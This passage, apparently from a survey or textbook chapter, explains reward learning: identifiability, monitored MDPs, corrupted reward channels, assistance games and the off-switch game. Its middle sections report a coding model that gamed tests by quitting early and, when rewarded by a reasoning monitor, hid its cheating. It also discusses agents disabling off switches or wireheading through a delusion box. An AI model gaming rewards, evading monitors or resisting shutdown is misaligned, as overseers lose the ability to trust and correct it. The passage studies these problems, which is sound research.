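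*RLAF* (2025) also starts from a formal task description and learns a reward from comparisons that the description implies. When the state is partly hidden, the reward can depend on the agent's belief, and the agent gets a bonus for gaining information. This keeps the incentive to gather information separate from the task reward, but someone has to set the size of the bonus. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) instead uses behaviour to estimate both what a person wants and how much effort they will spend on gathering information. It gives a set of possible answers because several combinations of the two can fit the same choices.

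### Two rewards that no demonstration can separate

Even if the owner sees everything and the robot has unlimited demonstrations, different rewards can explain the demonstrations equally well. *Identifiability* is the question of whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out the true reward.

Suppose a robot's owner comes home to either a jigsaw on the table or a bare table, depending on what the children did that day. The robot considers two reward functions for the evening.

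| Evening | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw on the table, owner works on it | 4 | 1 |
| Jigsaw on the table, owner puts it away | 2 | −1 |
| Bare table, owner reads | 3 | 3 |
| Bare table, owner watches television | 1 | 1 |

With β = 1, an owner with either reward works on the jigsaw 88% of the time when it is there, and reads 88% of the time when it isn't. The robot therefore can't learn which reward its owner has, however many evenings it watches. But the robot could put the jigsaw out before its owner gets home, which would be helpful under reward A and unhelpful under reward B.

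The robot can instead distinguish A from B by asking its owner to choose between an evening with the jigsaw and an evening of reading. The owner picks the jigsaw 73% of the time under A and 12% under B. If the owner picks the jigsaw in seven out of ten independent comparisons, the odds are more than 9,000 to 1 in favour of A.

Demonstrations leave the same freedom in longer problems. Take any function Φ that gives a number to each state, and change the reward to

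r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

where E is the average over the next state s′. When the agent adds up the discounted rewards, each Φ(s′) cancels at the next step, and only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. The demonstrator can't change the starting state, so the change affects no decision. In the jigsaw example, Φ is 3 when the jigsaw is on the table and 0 otherwise.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general theorem that an expert's behaviour identifies the reward only up to such a function, and credits it to work in econometrics in 2002 and machine learning in 2021. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to very general sets of states and actions, including continuous ones. It adds that demonstrations leave the reward undetermined in states the expert never visits.

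*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for every reward that fits a known policy π over a fixed number of steps:

rₜ(s, a) = log πₜ(a | s) + νₜ(s) − γ E[νₜ₊₁(s′)]

The function ν can be anything, as long as it is 0 at the end. If it is 0 everywhere, the reward for an action is the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes it. This reward fits the expert's behaviour perfectly, but it rewards a robot only for copying the expert and doesn't show what the expert was trying to achieve.

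Researchers can single out one reward by adding a condition, called a *normalisation*. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that one is needed because the expert's policy depends only on differences between actions in the same state. One common normalisation sets the reward for one action in each state to 0. If we set putting the jigsaw away and watching television to 0, working on the jigsaw and reading are both worth 2. The resulting reward is wrong under both A and B.

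Watching people in more varied situations can reveal more about the reward. If the owner could decide each morning whether to leave the jigsaw out, that decision would help to distinguish A from B.

### How much can comparisons reveal?

Under the logistic formula, when the owner sees everything relevant, the logarithm of the odds that they prefer ξ₁ to ξ₂ is β [G(ξ₁) − G(ξ₂)]. If the robot knew β and had unlimited answers about every pair, it could work out every difference in return, and so all the returns up to one added constant. The constant doesn't matter, because adding it to every option changes no choice.

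If β is unknown, the scale of the reward is unknown too. Suppose the robot asks an owner who wants the desk left alone to choose between leaving it and clearing it. The owner gives the right answer 98% of the time if clearing has a penalty of 40 and β is 0.1, but also if the penalty is 4 and β is 1. If the robot knows that a phone call has a penalty of 1, it can also ask the owner to choose between a call and no call. The owner prefers no call 52% of the time if β is 0.1 and 73% if β is 1, so enough answers to both questions would reveal β and the penalty for clearing the desk.

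The robot can learn how strongly the owner prefers one sure outcome to another from the owner's comparisons only because the owner makes mistakes. If the owner were perfectly consistent, these comparisons would reveal only the order of the outcomes, and the robot would have to ask about gambles instead.

Something similar happens with people who are still learning what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) first assume only that a person's average loss per choice, compared with the best option, shrinks towards zero. They prove that an observer can then do almost as well as the person by copying the person's latest choice. But no method is guaranteed to recover the whole reward function. Someone who likes thrillers best and always picks them loses nothing, whether they find comedies nearly as good or unbearable, so the observer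 can't tell which.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then consider a person who keeps choosing noisily and whose estimates of the rewards approach the truth. An observer who knows β can recover the rewards, up to an additive constant, from how often the person picks each option.

### Preferences or mistakes?

The Boltzmann model assumes that people make mistakes at random and rarely make ones that lose a lot of reward. Real mistakes often follow a pattern. Suppose an owner would gain 1 unit of reward by doing the laundry each evening, but puts it off on eight evenings out of ten. A robot that uses the model with β = 1, and considers only that doing the laundry gains or loses the owner 1 unit, is 99.8% sure after those ten evenings that it loses 1 unit. If the owner keeps putting the laundry off this often, watching for longer makes the robot even more certain of this wrong conclusion.

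The robot can also be wrong about which options the person had. If the owner puts the jigsaw under the sofa because the cupboard is locked, a robot that thinks the cupboard was open will conclude that the owner prefers the sofa. Jeon and colleagues warn about this risk, since nobody lists the options when a person gives a demonstration.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that a robot can't work out from behaviour alone both what its owner wants and how its owner makes mistakes. They describe a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The robot sees only the policy p(R), and for every reward function, some planner produces exactly that policy.

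One might hope that the simplest explanation is the right one. But several absurd explanations are very simple:

- The owner wants nothing and follows a fixed routine.
- The owner plans perfectly, and wants to do exactly what the owner does.
- The owner is perfectly irrational, and wants to avoid doing exactly what the owner does.

Any sensible explanation of behaviour has an opposite that is about equally simple, so a preference for simplicity can't rule the opposite out. An owner who puts the mugs away may like a tidy kitchen and act sensibly, or may hate a tidy kitchen and always act against their own preferences. The second explanation reverses both the reward and the planner, which takes only a few extra symbols.

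Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is much more complicated than the absurd ones. Their evidence is that human errors are full of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Like AIXI's prior, the comparison also depends on the programming language used to measure simplicity.

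Asking the owner doesn't avoid the problem, because an answer is also behaviour, and a person who always acts against their own wishes might answer against them too. So the robot needs some assumption about how wishes lead to actions. People make such assumptions about one another, and often agree on who has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions would be enough for the robot to learn the rest from data.

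RLHF normally uses the same rationality parameter, β, for every comparison. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes a modest fix, which is to change β where a cognitive bias may have affected the person's choice. Suppose a reward model considers the first of two answers equally likely to be better by 2 or worse by 2. If a person picks the first, the probability the model assigns to it being better rises from 50% to 88% with β = 1, but only to 60% with β = 0.2. Giving suspect choices less weight should limit the damage they do, but someone still has to decide which choices are suspect.

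## What if the reward signal is missing, costly or wrong?

Bayes-adaptive agents and AIXI both assume that a reward number arrives after every step. A household robot would get one only some of the time, because its owner can rate its work only while at home. The robot might also have to interrupt its owner to get a rating, and a faulty sensor could give it a wrong reward.

### Rewards that exist but don't show

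Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, study agents in a *monitored MDP*, which has three parts:

- The **environment** is an ordinary MDP with a reward rᴱ.
- The **monitor** is a second process with its own states, actions and reward rᴹ, which is usually a penalty. Its state might be whether the owner is at home or whether a sensor is on, and it can depend on what happens in the environment.
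- The **monitor function** determines what the agent sees in place of rᴱ. This is either a number or a blank, written ⊥.

As with the plant-watering robot, unseen rewards still count, so the agent tries to maximise the discounted sum of rᴱ + rᴹ over all steps. A robot that treated unseen rewards as 0 would learn to do its careless work when nobody was watching.

A better method is to keep a *reward model*, which estimates each reward from the times the agent saw it, and to use the estimate when the reward is missing. This works if the agent sees every reward often enough, so the agent needs an incentive to observe rewards.

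### Paying to look

In *active reinforcement learning*, the agent can choose at any step to see its reward, for a fixed penalty. Suppose the robot's usual way of loading the dishwasher earns 0.5 per load. A new way is equally likely to earn 1 every time or 0 every time, and asking the owner to inspect a load carries a penalty of 0.2.

The first trial of the new way earns 0.5 on average, so it loses nothing. Half the time, the inspection shows that the new way is better, and the robot gains 0.5 on every later load. With n loads left, the inspection is therefore worth 0.25(n − 1) minus the penalty of 0.2, so the robot should ask if it has at least two loads left. If the penalty were 2, it would need at least ten. In both cases it should ask only once.

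In a monitored MDP, the agent may have to do something else before it can see any rewards. Parisi and colleagues give the example of a corridor with a small coin at the near end, a large coin at the far end, and a button that makes the rewards visible. Let the corridor have five cells, with the agent in the second. The left coin is worth 0.1 and the right coin 1, and taking either ends the run. Pressing the button takes one step, has a penalty of 0.2 and shows the rewards for the rest of that run. With γ = 0.9, the returns are:

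| Plan | Return |
|---|---|
| Take the left coin | 0.10 |
| Take the right coin | 0.81 |
| Press the button, then take the left coin | −0.11 |
| Press the button, then take the right coin | 0.53 |

The best policy is never to press the button, but an agent that never presses it can't learn which coin is worth more. Over 100 runs, an agent that presses the button in the first two runs, once for each coin, earns a total of 79.8, while one that always takes the left coin earns 10.

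Many learning agents explore through *optimism*, which means they assume that an action is excellent until experience shows otherwise. This works when rewards are visible, because a disappointing reward lowers the estimate and the agent tries something else. In the corridor, an optimistic agent assumes that both coins are worth 1. It then values the left coin at 1, the right coin at 0.81, and pressing the button first at no more than 0.7. It takes the left coin and sees a blank, which doesn't change its estimate, so it keeps taking the left coin forever.

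Thompson sampling fails for the same reason, because the best plan under any hypothesis the agent picks leaves the button off. An agent that planned over its beliefs would press the button, just as the agent in the tiger problem listens, but this kind of planning is usually too slow.

Parisi and colleagues instead separate exploration from reward. Their agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state, and makes the least-tried combination its goal. If the goal's count is N after t steps, the agent heads for it whenever log(t)/N is above a threshold. With a threshold of 1, an agent at step 10,000 explores if it has tried any combination fewer than ten times. It learns how to reach its goals from a separate signal that it can always see, which is 1 when it reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. They prove that the share of time spent exploring shrinks to zero and that the agent converges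 to the best policy, if it can see every reward under some circumstances.

They tested the method in small grid worlds with five kinds of monitor. One hid half of the non-zero rewards at random. With the others, the agent took a penalty of 0.2 to see rewards, and sometimes also had to press a button, find the one expert who was available or complete a sequence of actions. In 100 runs of each test, only theirs of the six methods found the best policy in the vast majority of runs for every world and monitor. Optimism did best when every reward was visible and actions had predictable effects, but it settled on a worse policy even when rewards were just hidden at random.

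Trying everything is acceptable in a simulation, such as the test world where toxic clouds carried a penalty of 10. A real robot shouldn't have to walk through toxic clouds several times to learn that they are bad.

### Rewards that never show

Some rewards can never be observed. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an agent has three choices. Going right leads to a snake, and going up leads to gold bars. Going left leads to either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but the agent never sees which. An optimistic agent would go left forever, because it would never see evidence that the treasure isn't there.

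Kazemipour and colleagues consider every reward function that the agent could never rule out. They assign the lowest possible value to each reward the agent can never observe, then look for the best policy under that assumption. They call this policy *minimax-optimal*. It follows the same rule as maximin in the desk example, and under it the agent here goes up.

In one test, the treasure is worth 1, the gold 0.1 and the snake −10. Going left is then better on average only if the chance of treasure is above 92%, so assuming the worst makes sense unless there is strong evidence of treasure. If the snake were worth only −0.5, going left would be better on average whenever the chance of treasure was above 40%, but the minimax agent would still go up.

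Assuming the worst has another drawback: it discourages the agent from trying actions whose rewards it could see with some effort. The researchers' algorithm, Monitored MBIE-EB, therefore alternates between two kinds of episode. In *observe* episodes, the agent gets a bonus for trying actions whose reward it has never seen. After n failed attempts to see a reward, the main part of the bonus is

1 − exp(−β/n)

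which is an upper estimate of the chance of seeing the reward on the next attempt. With β = 3, it is 0.95 after one failure, 0.26 after ten and 0.03 after a hundred. In *optimise* episodes, the agent plans with the rewards it has seen and assumes the worst about the rest. In practice, the number of observe episodes grows only with the logarithm of the total.

Kazemipour and colleagues prove that, with suitable settings, the agent is within ε of the minimax-optimal value except during a number of steps that grows roughly as

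|S| |A| H / (ε³ (1 − γ)⁵ ρ)

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, H is the longest possible episode and ρ is the smallest non-zero chance of seeing a reward. If a sensor works 5% of the time instead of always, the bound is 20 times as large. They also prove, for a simpler problem, that no algorithm can avoid this dependence on ρ.

In a grid with some permanently hidden rewards, the algorithm found the minimax-optimal policy even when the monitor worked only 5% of the time. An agent that knew in advance how the monitor worked needed 30% fewer steps. The 2024 method kept entering the hidden cells because nothing corrected its random first guesses about them. On 48 benchmarks from the earlier work, the new algorithm did better on 43 and about as well on the other five.

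The hidden cells actually had a reward of −10, the lowest possible, so that test favoured an agent that assumes the worst. Kazemipour and colleagues also note that the older method would eventually find the minimax-optimal policy if its first guesses were pessimistic.

### Guessing from similar cases

These agents learn each reward separately, but a neural network can generalise, much as people can water every plant in a house without first seeing what happens to each one. Mohammedalamen and Bowling tested this with their plant-watering robot in a simulated room with more than 10¹⁸ possible states. The robot gains 1 for watering a dry plant, loses 1 for watering a wet one and loses 0.2 for spilling water on the floor.

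In the first test, the robot could see its reward by taking a penalty of 0.2. A robot with a learned reward model soon stopped checking. Robots using two simpler methods, which counted unseen rewards as 0 or ignored them, kept checking either all the time or whenever they watered a plant.

Next, the researchers made rewards visible only in the left half of the room. This problem is formally unsolvable, because the robot never gets evidence that plants on the right need water. The robot watered them properly anyway, because they looked like the plants on the left.

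Then the researchers added cacti to the right half. Watering a cactus carried a penalty of 1, which the robot never observed. It watered the cacti about as often as the other plants, although they looked different. This failure came from the assumption that what is good on the left is good on the right, which had solved the previous problem.

To make the robot more cautious, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models from different random starting points. The planner repeatedly draws ten of them and improves its policy's average reward under the few that give it the lowest reward. This average is low where the models' predictions differ, as they should for unfamiliar plants.

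The researchers tried this in a garden with several unfamiliar kinds of plant. A robot with a single reward model watered one of these kinds an average of 4.0 times per episode, and ordinary plants in the visible half 3.3 times. When the robot planned for the worst one or five of the ten models instead, it watered that unfamiliar kind about 80% less often and ordinary plants 16 to 30% more often.

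The figure of 4.0 is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 8.0. The garden also had cacti in the visible half, so the robot could learn not to water them. The test therefore doesn't show that caution would have saved the cacti in the earlier experiment.

### How fast can an agent learn from incomplete feedback?

For one-step problems, theorists have worked out how much incomplete feedback slows learning. In each round of a *partial monitoring* game, a learner picks an action and an opponent picks an outcome. These choices determine a loss and a feedback symbol, but the learner sees only the symbol. It knows the rules that determine both. The learner's *regret* is its total loss minus the total loss it would have had by always playing the single action that was best in hindsight.

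*Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) completed a classification of all such games with finitely many actions and outcomes. Over T rounds, the lowest regret a learner can guarantee grows in one of four ways. The third column omits constants and logarithms.

| Class | Growth of regret | Scale after a million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | √T | 1,000 |
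| Hard | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Hopeless | T | 1,000,000 |

The names come from *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (2011), which classified most games with two outcomes. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Finite Stochastic Partial Monitoring* (2012) reports that Piccolboni and Schindelhauer had already separated the hopeless games from the rest in 2001.

Lattimore and Szepesvári illustrate the classes with a spam filter. The filter incurs a loss of 1 for labelling a message wrongly and 0 for labelling it correctly, but receives no feedback on which labels were right. It can also answer "don't know", which has a loss of c and reveals whether the message was spam.

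- If c is 0, the game is trivial, because the filter can always answer "don't know".
- If c is above 0 and at most 1/2, the game is easy.
- If c is above 1/2, the game is hard.
- Without the "don't know" option, the game is hopeless.

To see why 1/2 is the boundary, suppose that a fraction q of messages is spam. The average loss is 1 − q if the filter labels everything as spam and q if it labels nothing as spam. With c = 0.2, "don't know" is the best answer whenever q is between 0.2 and 0.8, so the filter gets its information from an answer that is best, or nearly best, when it is unsure what to do. With c = 0.7, "don't know" is never the best answer. Even when half the messages are spam, it loses 0.2 more than either label, so the filter always takes on extra loss to get information.

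In general, whether a game is easy, hard or hopeless depends on how the learner can compare *neighbours*, which are actions that tie for best under some mixture of outcomes but are not the same in every case. In an easy game, the learner can estimate the difference in loss between any two neighbours by using only those two, or others that are equally good where the two tie. In a hard game, it sometimes has to use a worse action to make the comparison. In a hopeless game, it can't compare some neighbours at all. *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) describes the learner as giving up a little to get information in an easy game and a lot in a hard one.

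A rough calculation explains the exponent 2/3. If each look has a fixed extra loss, m looks add a loss proportional to m. The comparison still has an error of about 1/√m, which could cause a loss of up to T/√m over the whole game. The two losses are roughly equal when m is about T^(2/3), and each is then about T^(2/3). In an easy game, looking adds almost no loss when it matters, so the learner can look in almost every round. The error then falls to about 1/√T, and the total loss is about √T.

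The classification doesn't cover every one-step problem. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) extends it to games where the losses depend linearly on an unknown parameter, but leaves games with a continuous range of actions as an open question.

The choice between left, up and right is hopeless in this sense. An agent that always goes up loses 0.9 per round if the treasure is on the left, and one that always goes left loses 10.1 per round if the snake is there. Neither loss per round shrinks with longer play. Assuming the worst limits the loss, but it doesn't enable the agent to learn.

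### When the number is wrong

A wrong reward is harder for an agent to detect than a missing one, because it looks like any other reward. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) cites an agent in a boat-racing game that learned to score highly by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race.

Baker and others at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a reasoning language model they were training to write code had also found ways to earn its reward without solving the tasks. The reward depended on whether the code passed a set of tests. The model learned to make the program quit before all the tests had run, and to trigger an error that made the testing software skip them, both of which the grader counted as success.

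Everitt and colleagues model such cases as a *corrupt reward MDP*. This is an MDP with a true reward Ṙ(s), between 0 and 1, and a corruption function C that turns it into the reward the agent sees:

R̂(s) = C(s, Ṙ(s))

One example is a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and always reads 1 there. This error is harder to deal with than random noise because averaging a thousand readings from the shower still gives 1.

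Without assumptions about the errors, no agent can reliably do well. For every world with true reward Ṙ, there is a mirror world with true reward 1 − Ṙ, where different sensor errors produce exactly the same readings. The agent can't tell the two apart, so it behaves the same way in both. If its total true reward over t steps is G in the first world, it is t − G in the mirror world.

Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could get in the first world. The highest possible total in the mirror world is then t − m, and the agent's regrets in the two worlds are

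M − G and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m

These add up to M − m, so at least one is at least (M − m)/2. Suppose the robot can spend 100 steps either showering or baking cakes, and one of these earns 1 per step and the other 0. Whatever the robot does, it loses at least 50 in one of the two worlds, so it can do no better than tossing a coin at the start.

### A second source

The shower robot can learn about the shower only while standing in it, where its sensor is faulty. If it could ask someone in the kitchen, the sensor wouldn't affect the answer. Everitt and colleagues call feedback *decoupled* when an agent can learn about the reward of one state while it is in another.

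Suppose that feedback is corrupt in at most q places. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can learn the entire true reward function if it can get feedback about each state from at least one place that it knows to be safe, or from more than 2q places. In the second case, a majority vote must be right, so the agent needs three places if one may be corrupt and eleven if five may be. They think that stories about how people behave, or careful human evaluations back in the laboratory, could realistically meet these conditions. Watching what a person does often doesn't meet them, because each action reveals only how the person compares the states within reach.

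This guarantee assumes that errors depend on where the agent is, not on what it is asking about. If the owner wrongly thinks that a cupboard is tidy because its door is shut, asking from another room won't help.

A second source also stops being independent if the agent earns reward for satisfying it. Baker and others had another model read a coding model's written reasoning, and it caught much of the cheating. When they also rewarded the coding model for passing this check, it learned to keep cheating without mentioning it in its reasoning.

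If no second source is available, the agent can avoid optimising too hard. A *quantilising* agent picks at random among the states whose reward readings reach a cut-off, instead of going to the state with the highest reading. For 1,000 states, at most one of them corrupt, Everitt and colleagues' formula sets the cut-off at 1 − √(1/1,000), or about 0.968. If high rewards are common enough, at least 32 states pass, so the agent picks the corrupt one at most about 3% of the time. Its long-run regret is then at most 0.062 per step, while an agent that goes to the highest reading could lose nearly all the available reward.

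Random choice helps because faulty readings are most dangerous when an agent seeks them out. The guarantee requires high rewards to be common and errors to be rare. If only one state is truly good and a faulty sensor gives one other state an equally high reading, an agent that picks randomly between them ends up in the wrong state half the time.

### Is the signal the goal?

In 2011, Ring and Orseau imagined a *delusion box*, a device that lets an agent replace its observations with any others. The agent could use it to see the highest possible reward at every step, whatever was happening in its environment.

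If the reward signal is the goal, the agent should use the box. An agent like AIXI, which maximises the rewards it receives, makes no mistake by its own standard when it does so. Treating the signal as the goal has practical advantages. The designer doesn't have to specify how the signal relates to what people want, and the agent never dismisses correct feedback because it wrongly suspects a fault.

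If the reward signal is only evidence about the goal, it is useless when its reading would be the same whatever the true goal is. Monitored MDPs fit this view, since rewards still count when the agent cannot see them.

Everitt and colleagues report that researchers disagreed about how much this second view protects an agent that learns from a person's actions. Some argued that such an agent has no incentive to corrupt its own evidence. Others replied that it is just as vulnerable because it still depends on signals that could be wrong.

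Their results support part of each position. An agent that treats the signal as evidence has no reason to seek out a false reading, but it can still be wrong about which readings are false. Suppose one place in 1,000 truly earns a reward of 1, and a sensor fault makes one place in 100 always read 1. A robot that knows this and sees a reading of 1 in the shower should be 91% sure that the sensor is faulty. If faults affect only one place in 10,000, it should be 9% sure, and staying in the shower won't give it more evidence. Everitt and colleagues prove that, with feedback only about the current state, both kinds of agent can have nearly the worst possible regret, even in otherwise easy worlds with only two corrupt states.

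With enough independent sources, however, the average regret of the agent that treats the signal as evidence falls to zero in the long run. The same sources don't help an agent whose goal is the signal itself. If someone in the kitchen told it that the shower sensor was stuck at 1, it would have a reason to stand in the shower to collect that signal.

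## What changes when a person who knows the goal acts alongside the agent?

So far the robot has mostly used its owner as a source of evidence, by watching or phoning them. An owner who is at home while the robot works can also tidy part of the room, show the robot where things go, or switch it off. Owners who know the robot is learning from them may also behave differently than they would alone.

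An *assistance game* is a model in which a person and an agent share one reward that only the person knows at the start.

### Two players with one reward

An assistance game has these parts:

- A set of states, which both players can see.
- A set of actions for each player. The next state depends on both players' actions.
- A reward parameter θ, which only the person sees. Both players know how likely each value was beforehand.
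- A reward function R_θ(s, a_H, a_R), where a_H is the person's action and a_R is the robot's. Both players receive this reward.

Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) presented an early model of this setting, the *hidden-goal MDP*, in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*. In their model, the person follows a fixed policy and is in effect part of the robot's environment. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the person a second player, who can choose a policy with the robot in mind. They also point out that the robot shouldn't adopt the person's wishes as its own. For example, a robot that sees its owner get coffee every morning should learn to bring the owner coffee, not to want coffee itself.

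### When the person's behaviour is fixed

If the robot has a fixed human model, it can treat the person's actions as observations that depend on θ. The problem is then the same POMDP with θ in the hidden state, except that the person's actions also change the physical state. The robot's best policy in this POMDP is its *best response* to the human model.

Finding the best response is hard in general. Fern and colleagues prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete over a limited number of steps, even if every action has a fully predictable effect. Solving a POMDP with no randomness after the start is normally only NP-complete, but here the person's choices can be random. The proof relies on a person whose actions reveal nothing useful about the goal until it is too late.

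Helping a competent person can be much easier. Fern and colleagues consider an assistant that offers to do the person's next step, such as opening a folder. The person accepts the offer if it is useful and ignores it otherwise. A simple assistant always offers the step it thinks most likely. If the person's goal determines each step, then after a wrong offer the person takes a step that the assistant gave a probability of at most 1/2. Seeing that step at least doubles the probability the assistant gives to the true goal. With 1,024 equally likely folders, the assistant can make at most ten wrong offers before it knows which one the person wants.

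Fern and colleagues tried more general versions of this method in two computer games with human players and in a tool for finding folders. The assistants substantially reduced the users' work in all three.

### Why a person would teach

A person who takes the robot's learning into account may give up some reward to teach it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with an example in which a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The person first makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

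Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples and, acting alone, would make two. A robot that expects this behaviour concludes only that θ is below 0.5, and acts as if θ were 0.25, the average of the remaining values.

| Person makes | Worth | Robot then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51.00 |

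The person gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1. The same reasoning applies whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.446 and 0.554). A robot that knows this should no longer take one item of each kind to mean that θ is exactly 0.5.

In a simulated test, a simulated person steered a robot around a grid, and the robot then had to continue alone. An expert who was only collecting reward went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A teacher visited both good areas. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot did better after the teacher's demonstrations than after the expert's. It did best when it expected the person to be fairly but not perfectly rational. Because all the demonstrators were simulated, the test doesn't show that real people teach this way.

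A person who knows the goal can sometimes teach the agent best by doing nothing. In a cooking task from *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the person waits one turn because picking any ingredient would probably mislead the robot about the recipe. The paper describes this waiting as pure signalling, since it would be a mistake for someone cooking alone.

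Because the robot and the person share a reward, the robot has a reason to ask questions and the person has a reason to answer helpfully. Asking is worthwhile if the answer improves the robot's later actions enough to outweigh the penalty for asking, as in the desk example.

To find the best pair of policies, imagine a coordinator who sees everything except θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the person a rule that assigns an action to each possible θ. The coordinator faces a single-agent POMDP with |S| × |Θ| hidden states, where |S| is the number of physical states and |Θ| is the number of possible values of θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this construction to prove that at least one best pair of policies depends only on the physical state and the robot's belief about θ.

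This is much easier than the general problem of two cooperating players who each have private observations. But with ten actions and 20 values of θ, the coordinator must still choose among 10²⁰ possible rules for the person.

### What if the two players expect different things?

A coordinator could tell the person and the robot what each action means. In a real house, nobody does this, so the robot may look for a lesson in an action that wasn't meant to teach it anything.

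*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* uses a small building task to show both the benefit and the risk. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person adds one block, then the robot adds another. Under goal A, both new blocks belong at the side. Under goal B, one belongs at the side and the other on top, in either order. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1.

A *literal* robot assumes that the person acts as if alone. When acting alone, someone who wants A always starts at the side, and someone who wants B does so half the time. If the robot's initial belief in A is b, a block at the side raises it to 2b/(1 + b). With b = 0.2, this is only 1/3, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes B. If the person starts on top, the robot puts its block at the side, which also completes B. When b is below 1/3, a person who wants A can't get it, however rational the robot thinks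 the person is.

But someone who wants B loses nothing by always starting on top, so the two players can use a block at the side to mean A. The robot can work out this convention by predicting how a person would act to influence a literal robot, then interpreting the person's actions accordingly. The method is exact when each goal has its own signal that loses no reward, a condition the paper calls *action-separable*. The algorithm that checks this condition takes time proportional to the number of goals times the number of each player's actions.

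The robot is now *corrigible* in the sense that a person who uses the convention can steer it to either goal, whatever it believed at first. But what if the person doesn't know the convention? With b = 0.2, the average total rewards are:

| | Person acts as if alone | Person uses the convention |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Robot that expects the convention | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The robot that expects to be taught does worse with a person who isn't teaching, because it takes every block at the side to mean A. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* acknowledges that earlier researchers raised this concern, but argues that such a robot still gives people more control because it responds more strongly to what they do. This is an advantage for people who learn how the robot responds, but the paper's experiments used simulated people.

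Two players can also develop a convention by playing repeatedly. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game of T rounds in which the person may want something different each round. The person acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both see the reward. If each player has ten actions and the person has 20 possible wishes, there are 10³⁰ pairs of policies, too many to try.

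Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give the first efficient learning algorithms for this game with a guarantee on the total reward:

total reward ≥ (1 − 1/e) × best total − a term that grows roughly as T^(3/4)

Here "best total" is what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, and 1 − 1/e is about 0.63. The factor comes from diminishing returns, because giving a meaning to one more of the person's actions helps less when the others already cover most wishes. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a better factor unless RP = NP, which most researchers think is false.

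The person's algorithm rarely changes the convention, and the assistant's algorithm adapts quickly when the convention does change. If the two players agree on a code beforehand, the person can announce each new convention directly, and the last term grows only as √T. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that term is about 1,000 after a million rounds with the code and 32,000 without it.

The guarantee requires the person to follow a particular algorithm, which few people would do. It also assumes that the assistant sees its reward after every round, so it doesn't help a robot whose owner never says whether it did well.

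### Leaving the off switch alone

A person who knows the goal can also stop the robot. Does the robot have any reason to let them?

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the robot three choices. It can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, for a reward of 0. Or it can announce its plan and wait for the person to allow the action or switch the robot off.

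In the earlier example of the owner's desk, clearing it earns 10 with probability 0.7 and loses 40 otherwise. We assume that waiting for approval carries no penalty and that the owner never makes a mistake.

- Clearing at once is worth −5, as before.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

In general, let U be the action's value to the person. Someone who allows the action exactly when U is positive turns its value into max(U, 0), and

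E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

so waiting is never worse than the other two options. It is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The argument is the same as for the value of information, with the owner's decision as the observation.

The robot has reason to wait because the owner's decision depends on what the owner wants. If lightning, rather than the owner, had a one-half probability of switching the robot off regardless of U, waiting would be worth −2.5 and the robot should switch itself off.

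### When the robot becomes sure

The advantage of waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, *The Off-Switch Game* gives the advantage as

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

where π(U) is the probability that the person allows the action, π′ is its slope, and Pr(C) is the probability that the person overrides the robot's best guess. With a person who never errs and a mean of 5, waiting is worth 1.98 more than acting when σ is 10, but only 0.004 more when σ is 2. A tiny penalty for waiting would then be enough to make the robot act alone.

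Now suppose the owner of the desk gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. If p is the robot's belief that the owner wants it cleared, waiting is worth

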